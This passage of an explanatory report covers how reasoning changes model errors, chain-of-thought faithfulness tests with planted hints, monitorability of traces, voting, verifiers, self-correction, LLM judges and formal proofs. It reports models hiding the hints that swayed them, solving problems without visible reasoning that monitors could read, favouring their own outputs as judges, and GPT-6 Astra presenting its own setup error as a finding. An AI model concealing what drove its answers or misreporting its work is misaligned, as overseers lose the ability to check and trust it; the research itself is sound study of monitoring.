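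Training a model to reason may have a different effect from letting a trained model reason for longer. Jung and Gonen cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer the questions in AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions. This is likely because such training rewards a guess that happens to be right but usually doesn't reward "I don't know". Wang and colleagues' training method, for example, gives a right answer +1 and anything else −1, so it penalizes admitting ignorance as much as inventing a wrong answer.

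Liu and colleagues compared the same models with and without thinking. They gave the models the record of a long session at a computer terminal and asked questions about it, some of which couldn't be answered from the record. Sonnet 4.6 handled the unanswerable questions correctly 58.7% of the time without thinking and 61.5% to 64.4% of the time with it. GPT-5.5 scored 80.8% without thinking, 77.9% at low effort, 76.9% at medium, 84.3% at high and 78.6% at extra high. With only about 100 of these questions, the declines amount to two to four questions and could easily be due to chance.

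Without thinking, GPT-5.5 made 72 errors, about 20 of them on unanswerable questions. At high effort, it made only 18 errors, but about 16 were on unanswerable questions. A person checking the high-effort answers would have far fewer errors to find, and nearly all of them would be definite answers to questions that the record can't settle.

### When the mix of errors changes

The industrial coding results in *IndustryCode* also show a change in the mix of errors, but the paper doesn't state what its error percentages are out of. For ByteDance's Doubao 1.6, the percentages for the six types of error add up to 43.0% with thinking off and 84.1% with it on. They can't be shares of all failures, since those would add up to 100%. They don't look like failure rates over all tasks either, because failures would then have nearly doubled, but the model's accuracy on individual coding tasks rose from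 24.4% to 27.7%.

One way to compare the two modes is to rescale each mode's percentages to total 100%. This assumes that the percentages within a mode share the same base and that each failure has only one type.

| Type of error | Reported, off | Reported, on | Rescaled, off | Rescaled, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% | 27% | 1% |
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% | 4% | 35% |
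| Misread problem | 15.0% | 30.4% | 35% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% | 20% | 15% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% | 10% | 11% |
| Cut-off answer | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3% | 2% |

On this reading, reasoning failures almost disappeared and context confusion replaced them, while most other shares hardly changed. Hallucinations fell as a share of errors, even though the reported figure rose.

In context confusion, text from the task description ends up in the program. In one example, the model copied a background note about measuring vegetation into its code without marking it as a comment. This error is easy to detect because it stops the program from running. A reasoning failure can be harder to notice because the program may run normally and produce a wrong number. The new mix of errors might therefore be easier to check, even if the model fails almost as often.

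Doubao 1.6 is a weak model, and the effect of thinking varied among the others. Thinking raised accuracy on individual tasks in four of the six pairs of thinking and non-thinking models in *IndustryCode* and lowered it in two. Kimi K2's accuracy fell the most, from 46.8% to 37.6%.

Thinking can also change which way a model tends to be wrong. *SyntaxBench* tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could identify palindromes, strings of letters that read the same backwards. When the prompt included four worked examples, thinking lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. It made the model less likely to answer "yes". The model missed 37 of 400 palindromes without thinking and 91 with it, while the number of non-palindromes it wrongly accepted fell from one in 400 to zero.

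The effect depended on whether the prompt included an example. Thinking raised accuracy on the same task from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one. A team that tested thinking with one version of a prompt could therefore get the opposite result after adding an example.

### What predicts harm

Thinking is more likely to add errors on easy tasks, where the model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. The break-even formula for human review applies here too, if thinking is treated as a review of the model's first answer. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected about 25% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and spoiled about 14% of its right ones. At those rates, thinking breaks even when the model is wrong 37% of the time without it (14 ÷ (25 + 14), allowing for rounding). On easier questions, where the model is wrong less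 often than that, thinking would add more errors than it removed.

In practice, the rates would change too. A model is probably more confident in its answers to easy questions and so less likely to change them. Thinking improved Qwen3-32B's already high score on the graph task described earlier, so a high score doesn't mean that thinking will do harm.

Missing knowledge is another warning sign, but reasoning may reduce accuracy more when the model has partial knowledge than when it has none. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got only 4.2% right without thinking and 5.0% with it, so it had almost no right answers to lose. On questions like these, the main danger is that the model invents an answer when it should decline. Giving the model a reliable source to consult addresses both the lost accuracy and the invented answers.

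Open-ended simulation is the least certain of the warning signs, because thinking helped GPT-5.5 so much at chess. The risk seems higher when the rules are unfamiliar or the model has conflicting information about them.

It is harder to predict which individual questions a model will get wrong because of thinking. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to decide, for each question, whether the 8-billion-parameter model should think. This gave 54.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, worse than thinking every time (56.4%). Always choosing the better mode would have given 63.9%.

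They had more success with changing how the model reasons. During training, the model attempted each question six times with thinking and twice without, and the training favoured attempts that scored above the group's average. Correct direct attempts raised that average, so the training penalised wrong thinking attempts more heavily. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA to 58.0%, compared with 56.9% for similar training that used only thinking attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 9.0%. Some of the harm therefore comes from how developers train models to reason, and better training can reduce it.

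## Does the visible reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Visible reasoning shows only part of how a model reached its answer. Models often leave out something that changed the answer. They also rely on their written steps much more for long calculations than for easy questions, where they may barely use them.

Visible reasoning that doesn't show how a model reached its answer is a bigger problem for reviewers when the steps don't prove the answer. If a model works out a greatest common divisor and every line is right, the answer is right, however the model found it. But correct steps don't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Suppose a doctor tells a model that she suspects pneumonia and asks what the patient has. The model cites the fever, the cough and the crackling sound in the lungs, and concludes that it is pneumonia. A reviewer can confirm that the patient has all three signs and that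 they fit pneumonia. But if the model agreed only because the doctor had suggested pneumonia, it might have argued equally well for bronchitis had she suggested that. In that case, finding no flaw in the steps is little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They plant a hint in the question and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning, or they change the reasoning steps and check whether the answer changes.

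### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a physics question with four options. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of physics believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model now answers D, the hint has probably changed its answer. If its reasoning supports D with physics and never mentions the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful. Runs in which the model keeps its answer, or switches to A or C, aren't counted as faithful or unfaithful.

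In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning mentions the cues that influence their answers. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that cues such as a supposed expert's answer consistently swayed the models, but their reasoning did not mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking trace was not evidence of a complete one.

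Young ran this test on 12 open models, whose full traces anyone can read, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint gave as the source of the answer | Share acknowledged |
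|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two hints acknowledged least often in the models' reasoning are also the most like ordinary use, where stolen answer keys are rare. People often tell a model what they think the answer is, and a long conversation includes the model's own earlier answers.

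The exact rates are uncertain. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. The rates also depend on how the traces are judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for the main results. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

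Some answers may also have changed by chance, so the model would have had no influence to report. A sixth hint gives a rough upper limit on how often this happened. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to position A. Models switched to that answer in 186 of about 6,000 runs. Even if all those switches happened by chance, the same number of chance switches would explain only a fifth of the cases in which a model followed the expert without acknowledging it, and less than half of the unacknowledged cases involving its own earlier answer.

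Training models to reason seems to make their visible reasoning a better guide to how they reached an answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that ordinary models rarely mentioned cues planted in their prompts. Reasoning models mentioned them more often, though how often varied widely by cue.

### Changing the steps

A model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning and still use the steps it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the steps. One question stated that 30% of a population own at least one TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in its working to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which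 was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%. Since the false step changed the answer, the model was using its working.

They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the science questions, then, the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything. Cox and colleagues' success in predicting answers before the first step supports the same conclusion.

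A model can rely heavily on its reasoning steps without becoming much more accurate. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested relied on its steps more for a set of logic questions than for any other task except algebra, yet the steps raised its accuracy on the logic questions by only one percentage point. A reviewer therefore can't assume that steps which shaped an answer also improved it.

Larger models relied less on their written steps. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. When models added numbers, their reliance on the steps fell as the models grew and as the sums became easier. This is probably because a more capable model can work out more of the answer before it writes anything. An organisation that upgrades its model may then get better answers but less informative reasoning.

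A more recent experiment shows that the result depends on how researchers change the reasoning trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of four sizes a question, the documents containing the answer, and an edited copy of the model's own trace. Replacing the right answer in the trace with a wrong one made 40% to 58% of previously correct answers wrong, even though the models still had the documents. Deleting a step did so for only 5% to 11%, and rewording the trace for 1% to 3%.

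The models were therefore copying the conclusion of the trace much of the time. A finished trace usually still contains its conclusion after losing one step, so this copying doesn't show that the steps were unnecessary for reaching that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues' test is more informative about whether the steps were needed, because the model had to continue from the mistake.

The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that the hint test marks as unfaithful, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is a reasonable test of whether the model used its reasoning, but it wouldn't help the reviewer of the pneumonia case. The model might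 need its list of symptoms to reach the diagnosis and still have chosen those symptoms because of what the doctor suggested.

### Do the steps have to mean anything?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) that treating the text before an answer as a record of thinking is dangerous. Training usually rewards only the answer, so the text before it need not make sense to a person.

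Ordinary reasoning traces are too loosely worded for a program to check every step, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used artificial problems in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a standard search algorithm, which a program can verify. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached correct solutions through invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on steps taken from unrelated mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

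Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on artificial school maths problems. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers from a model trained only on valid traces had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors of arithmetic or form, but used the wrong quantity in a step. In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. A model that needs the number of glands per manatee could use the number of manatees instead and get the same total. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake, which would give a wrong answer if the two numbers differed.

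The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. They trained every model on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
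| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 10% row supports Kambhampati's group, because that model never produced a trace that passed the checks but still did as well as the model trained on valid traces. But a lightly shuffled trace still contains most of the right numbers in roughly the right places, so it can fail a strict check without being meaningless.

The last row supports both sides. Models trained on traces from other problems solved 82% of the familiar problems, including nearly all of those with up to four operations but only about 30% of those with eleven. They may have solved the short problems without using the traces. With irrelevant steps, they did little better on the long problems than if they had answered zero every time.

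That is roughly what the other side of the dispute would predict. A model can do only limited computation per token, so a long enough problem should force it to rely on the intermediate results it writes down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that training searches for chains of thought that lead to high-reward answers, so those chains should contain thinking that helps the model reach its answer.

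OpenAI also tested whether the traces of large models are informative in practice. For some maths problems with only a few routes to a solution, experts listed the routes, and a second model tried to tell from the trace which steps the first had taken. In other tests, OpenAI planted hints or looked for behaviour such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, the second model did substantially better when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally more informative. But scores were very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user, much as Young's models often failed to mention the expert.

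The two sides partly address different questions. The experiments with artificial problems show that a right answer doesn't guarantee valid steps, and that a trace can improve accuracy without being a valid argument. They involve small models trained on a single task, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in a large commercial model. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. OpenAI's tests show that a trace can reveal a lot about what a large model did, though some of its steps may still be wrong or missing. For error checking, a trace therefore deserves more weight as a guide to a long calculation than as an explanation of a quick judgement, and a reviewer still has to check each step against the question.

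### Solving hard problems without written steps

The argument that hard problems force a model to use its steps depends on what counts as hard, and that is changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve ones that would take the student at most 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict better after that stage also reason better without written steps.

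*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar but rougher figure for a wider range of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes for problems the model solves half the time. The model came close to the top score on those tasks, which makes a precise estimate difficult.

These results give a reviewer less reason to assume that the newest models need their written steps to reach an answer, although the models may still use the steps when they write them. One option is to use a smaller model at higher reasoning effort. OpenAI found in 2025 tests that this could produce more informative reasoning with only a small loss of capability, but it required more computation.

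### Summaries in place of traces

All these tests use the full trace, whereas users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products see at most a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the same appears to be true of Google's. These users have to consider both whether the summary reflects the trace and whether the trace reflects what determined the answer. If a model acknowledged a hint in 70% of its traces and the summaries kept half of those acknowledgements, users would see an acknowledgement in only 35% of cases. A summary can also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was by leaving out a false step or a long period of indecision.

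Young's results show how much can disappear between a trace and the text meant for the user, although he did not test summaries. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Some of this drop is to be expected, because keyword searches also count passing mentions and a final answer is usually much shorter than a trace. But whatever the reason for an omission, a reader who sees only the final text is not told about the hint.

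Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer does not reliably reveal how it reached that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces, which usually made them leave that item out of the answer. When asked to explain the answer, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought's influence in 35.3% of cases if the thought was plausible and 5.1% if it was extreme. The largest Qwen3 model disclosed the influence of extreme thoughts in 17.9% of cases. OpenAI found that follow-up questions revealed more about the original answer, but the improvement was smaller for a monitor that saw only the model's reply and not its new chain of thought.

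A reviewer can still use the hint test, because it doesn't require the trace. In the pneumonia case, she can ask the question again in a new conversation without the doctor's suspicion, or with a different one, and repeat each version a few times to allow for chance. If the diagnosis changes with the suggestion, the listed symptoms alone did not determine it. If the diagnosis stays the same, she has ruled out one bad influence, but the model could still be wrong for another reason.

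## Can software check the steps before a person sees them?

Software can reliably check a calculation, a program's behaviour or a formal proof. A language model is a much weaker checker, because models often repeat their own mistakes and each other's.

### Taking a vote

One simple check is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes several chains of thought, picking its tokens with some randomness so that the chains differ. A program then counts how often each final answer appears and ignores the steps. With 40 chains, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than free text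 such as letters or reports.

Suppose a model writes five independent chains, each with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The right answer wins a majority if at least three chains reach it:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

Together these come to about 84%. Exactly two chains are right another 13% of the time, and their answer still wins the vote if the three wrong answers all differ. If wrong answers never matched, the vote would be right about 97% of the time.

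But a model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it on every attempt. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three-quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its average is still 70%. A vote of five raises its accuracy to 99% on the easier questions and lowers it to under 1% on the harder ones, so overall accuracy is about 75%. More chains wouldn't help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which here is 25%.

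According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6, and no number of attempts is worth more than about 3.3. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not solve this problem.

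Reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two sizes of Qwen3 answer 1,171 problems eight times each, with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, they matched 77% of the time with thinking and 65% without. But thinking also reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On a set of maths problems, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors from both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, so they gained only about one percentage point from generating eight times as many answers.

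Agreement between attempts is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' coursework and nobody recorded the model versions. In 280 comparisons, Althoubi found no way of giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident that reliably beat a plain vote.

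Using different models adds only limited variety. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the panel probably explain part of that gap.

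For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right one about 99% of the time, so it is doubtful that this result shows the group "knows" the answer, as the paper suggests.

An organisation can choose how many models must agree before it accepts an answer, rather than rely on a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models to set that number, depending on whether a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection is worse. A benefits office could, for example, require all its models to agree before it refuses a claim, but that won't stop an error that all the models share.

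### Checking the answer or checking each step

Unlike a vote, a verifier can take the reasoning into account. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains two main kinds of verifier. An answer-level verifier uses the question and the worked solution to give a single yes or no on the final answer. A step-level verifier marks every step as correct or incorrect before it gives a verdict on the answer, and one version also writes a reason for each mark.

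In the lease example, a tenant who gives 90 days' notice on 1 March can leave on 30 May. If the model answers 30 April, an answer-level verifier can only reject the answer, while a step-level verifier can accept the notice period and mark the date calculation as wrong. This is useful because models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is, as Tyen and colleagues found in work that *AhaPro* (2026) cites.

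Developers use verifiers to choose among several chains, to abandon a bad chain early, and to reward good steps in training. But a verifier guiding a search sometimes ranks candidate solutions wrongly or abandons a path that would have worked. According to *AhaPro*, these mistakes limit how much a longer search can help.

A step-level verifier usually learns from steps that someone has already marked. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released PRM800K with it, a set of about 800,000 human judgements of steps in maths solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that supervising the steps can improve reasoning.

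Having people mark each step is expensive, so researchers also produce marks automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known right answer. If eight of ten continuations from the third step succeed but only one of ten from the fourth does, the fourth step is probably wrong.

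This method measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is valid. In Puduppully and colleagues' marsh problem, a step that used the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would get a high score.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier without labels for individual steps. The verifier writes out its reasoning, marks the steps and judges the answer, but is rewarded only for judging the answer correctly. This training also made it better at checking the steps.

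Checking steps during training can produce a more accurate model. *PRIME* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with a reward for right answers alone, and then with a reward that also depended on whether gpt-oss-120b judged the reasoning valid. The second reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger one. According to the paper, this is because rewarding answers alone encourages lucky guesses.

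Models reach right answers through bad reasoning more often on some tasks than on others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found this very rare in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right one. Puduppully and colleagues found it much more often on their hardest artificial problems. However, they had a program check every step, while the other paper relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have missed subtle mistakes.

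A guess between two possible answers is right half the time, so checking the steps should matter more for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, than for the maths problems researchers mostly study.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that step-level verifiers can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. They may also reward fluent but incorrect solutions, according to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper got its best results by using step scores only to compare solutions whose final answers it had already checked.

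### Can a model correct itself?

People often ask a model to check its own work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tests this by having a model answer a question, get a critique of that answer, and write a new answer using the critique. The model receives no outside information.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their reasoning in this way. *AhaPro* adds that models may even change right answers to wrong ones. A model may catch an arithmetic error on a second reading, but if it wrongly gave the notice period as 60 days the first time, it will probably do so again.

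Like human review, self-correction can do harm when a model is already accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, and self-correction fixes 20% of its wrong answers but makes 3% of its right ones wrong, its accuracy falls to 89.3%.

Reasoning models recover from their mistakes more often than instruct models, but further checking can still make their answers worse. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point. This may be partly because harder questions lead to both. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) also cites two studies in which self-correction lowered scores on harder tests.

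Much stronger models can still miss their own mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is only one case, but it shows why rereading may not be enough, since the report was consistent with the data and the mistake was in how Astra had set up the experiment.

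### Correction with outside information

A calculator, a test suite or a retrieved document can give the model information it didn't have when it made the mistake. *More Yap Less Meaning* treats this kind of feedback separately from a model's feedback on its own output, and results for one provide little evidence about the other.

Each source of information catches a different kind of mistake. A date calculator would correct 30 April to 30 May if the model entered 90 days. If the model had misread the lease and entered 60 days, the calculator would return 30 April and appear to confirm the wrong answer. To correct that error, the model would need to reread the lease.

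Running a program catches some errors, such as when Doubao 1.6 copied background notes into its programs. If a program runs but returns a wrong number, detecting the error takes a test with a known right answer. A model that writes both the program and the test may make the same mistake in both, so an independently written test is stronger evidence.

### Models as judges

Besides writing critiques for a human reviewer, a model can accept or reject an output itself. This check is less useful if the model makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the output.

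Suppose one model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong, and a second model, also right 90% of the time, answers the same questions with errors independent of the first model's. The second model would disagree with nine of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. Always taking the second model's answer would leave accuracy at 90%, but a person who correctly settled the 18 disagreements would leave only one error. If the two models shared six of their ten errors, they would disagree on only eight questions, and the six shared errors would go unnoticed.

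*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and that the overlap is greater when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. A judge from another developer is therefore a better choice, but the benefit is smaller if both models are very accurate.

The overlap should be greatest when a model judges its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that to judge an answer, a model has to work out what it would have answered. A second copy of the same model is therefore more likely to approve the first copy's answer.

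Models also tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models or people, according to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. A company that let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's could therefore end up with the worse one. The employee's draft may well be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more.

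### Machine-checked proof

Software gives its strongest guarantee when a model writes a formal proof. The model states a claim in a precise language such as Lean and writes a proof in which every step must follow from fixed rules. A small program called a proof checker then tests each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucinations don't matter here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

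In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because software checked the proof, people don't need to read it. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The original 1995 proof was 129 pages and took months to verify.

The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A program can pass a billion of these tests and still crash on the next input, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its conditions.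 Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library could meet that standard and still produce wrong output, such as upside-down pictures.

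A person still has to judge whether the claim is the right one. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The claim should also state that the output contains the same items as the input. Spotting this gap takes some thought, but reading a two-line claim is far easier than reading a proof that may run to thousands of lines.

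### What is left for a person

Most everyday questions have no formal statement to prove, so a person has to combine weaker checks. For the four errors in the lease example, the work might divide like this:

| Error | What software can do | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| False fact: 60 days' notice | Compare the answer with the lease | That this is the right lease, with all its amendments |
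| Faulty inference: 30 April | Recalculate the date | That the right notice period and start date went in |
| Misread question: when the landlord may end the lease | Flag a mismatch, unless the checking model misreads the question too | That the answer deals with what the tenant asked |
| Omission: no mention of the penalty | Look for items on a prepared list | That the list includes everything that matters to this tenant |

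Software is most dependable at catching faulty calculations, and false facts when it has a reliable source to check them against. It is weaker at catching misread questions and omissions, because somebody first has to decide what the tenant wanted to know and what a good answer should include.

Good software checks also change whether a full human review is worthwhile. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and software fixes 60% of those errors without adding any, 2% of answers are still wrong. The illustrative reviewer from the first section breaks even at an error rate of about 2.4%, so reviewing every answer as before would raise the error rate to about 2.3%. She would probably do more good by checking the source documents and comparing each answer with the question than by repeating the calculations.

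## Does showing the reasoning help a person catch errors?

Showing the reasoning helps people catch errors when they can easily check each step themselves. When they can't, it mainly makes them more willing to accept right answers, and they accept wrong ones about as often as they would without it. A well-written argument for a wrong answer may even make people more likely to accept that answer.

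### When the reader can't solve the problem

Palod and colleagues tested people who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem. They gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents each time they were correct.

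Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the question and the answer. The other four groups each saw a different kind of explanation as well: R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

The trace raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 60.9% to 76.0%. Its effect on wrong answers follows from overall accuracy, which rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. Since half the answers were right, overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. So the share of wrong answers rejected was:

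- Answer only: 2 × 53.8% − 60.9% = 46.7%
- Answer and trace: 2 × 60.4% − 76.0% = 44.8%

The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, and the table uses these. They differ slightly from the other figures and imply that people rejected 45.8% of wrong answers without the trace and 46.0% with it. By both sets of figures, the trace made almost no difference to how many errors people caught.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
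|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. By their formula, it was highest in the group that saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower in the group that saw the trace (41.9%). Yet they write in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, and in their abstract they call traces "persuasive but not informative". They attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. But the other groups had the same limits, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the comparison.

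The traces led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones, so they seem to have carried some useful information. Merely persuasive traces should have increased acceptance of both. But the evidence is thin because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could hide an increase of several percentage points in how many they accepted. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

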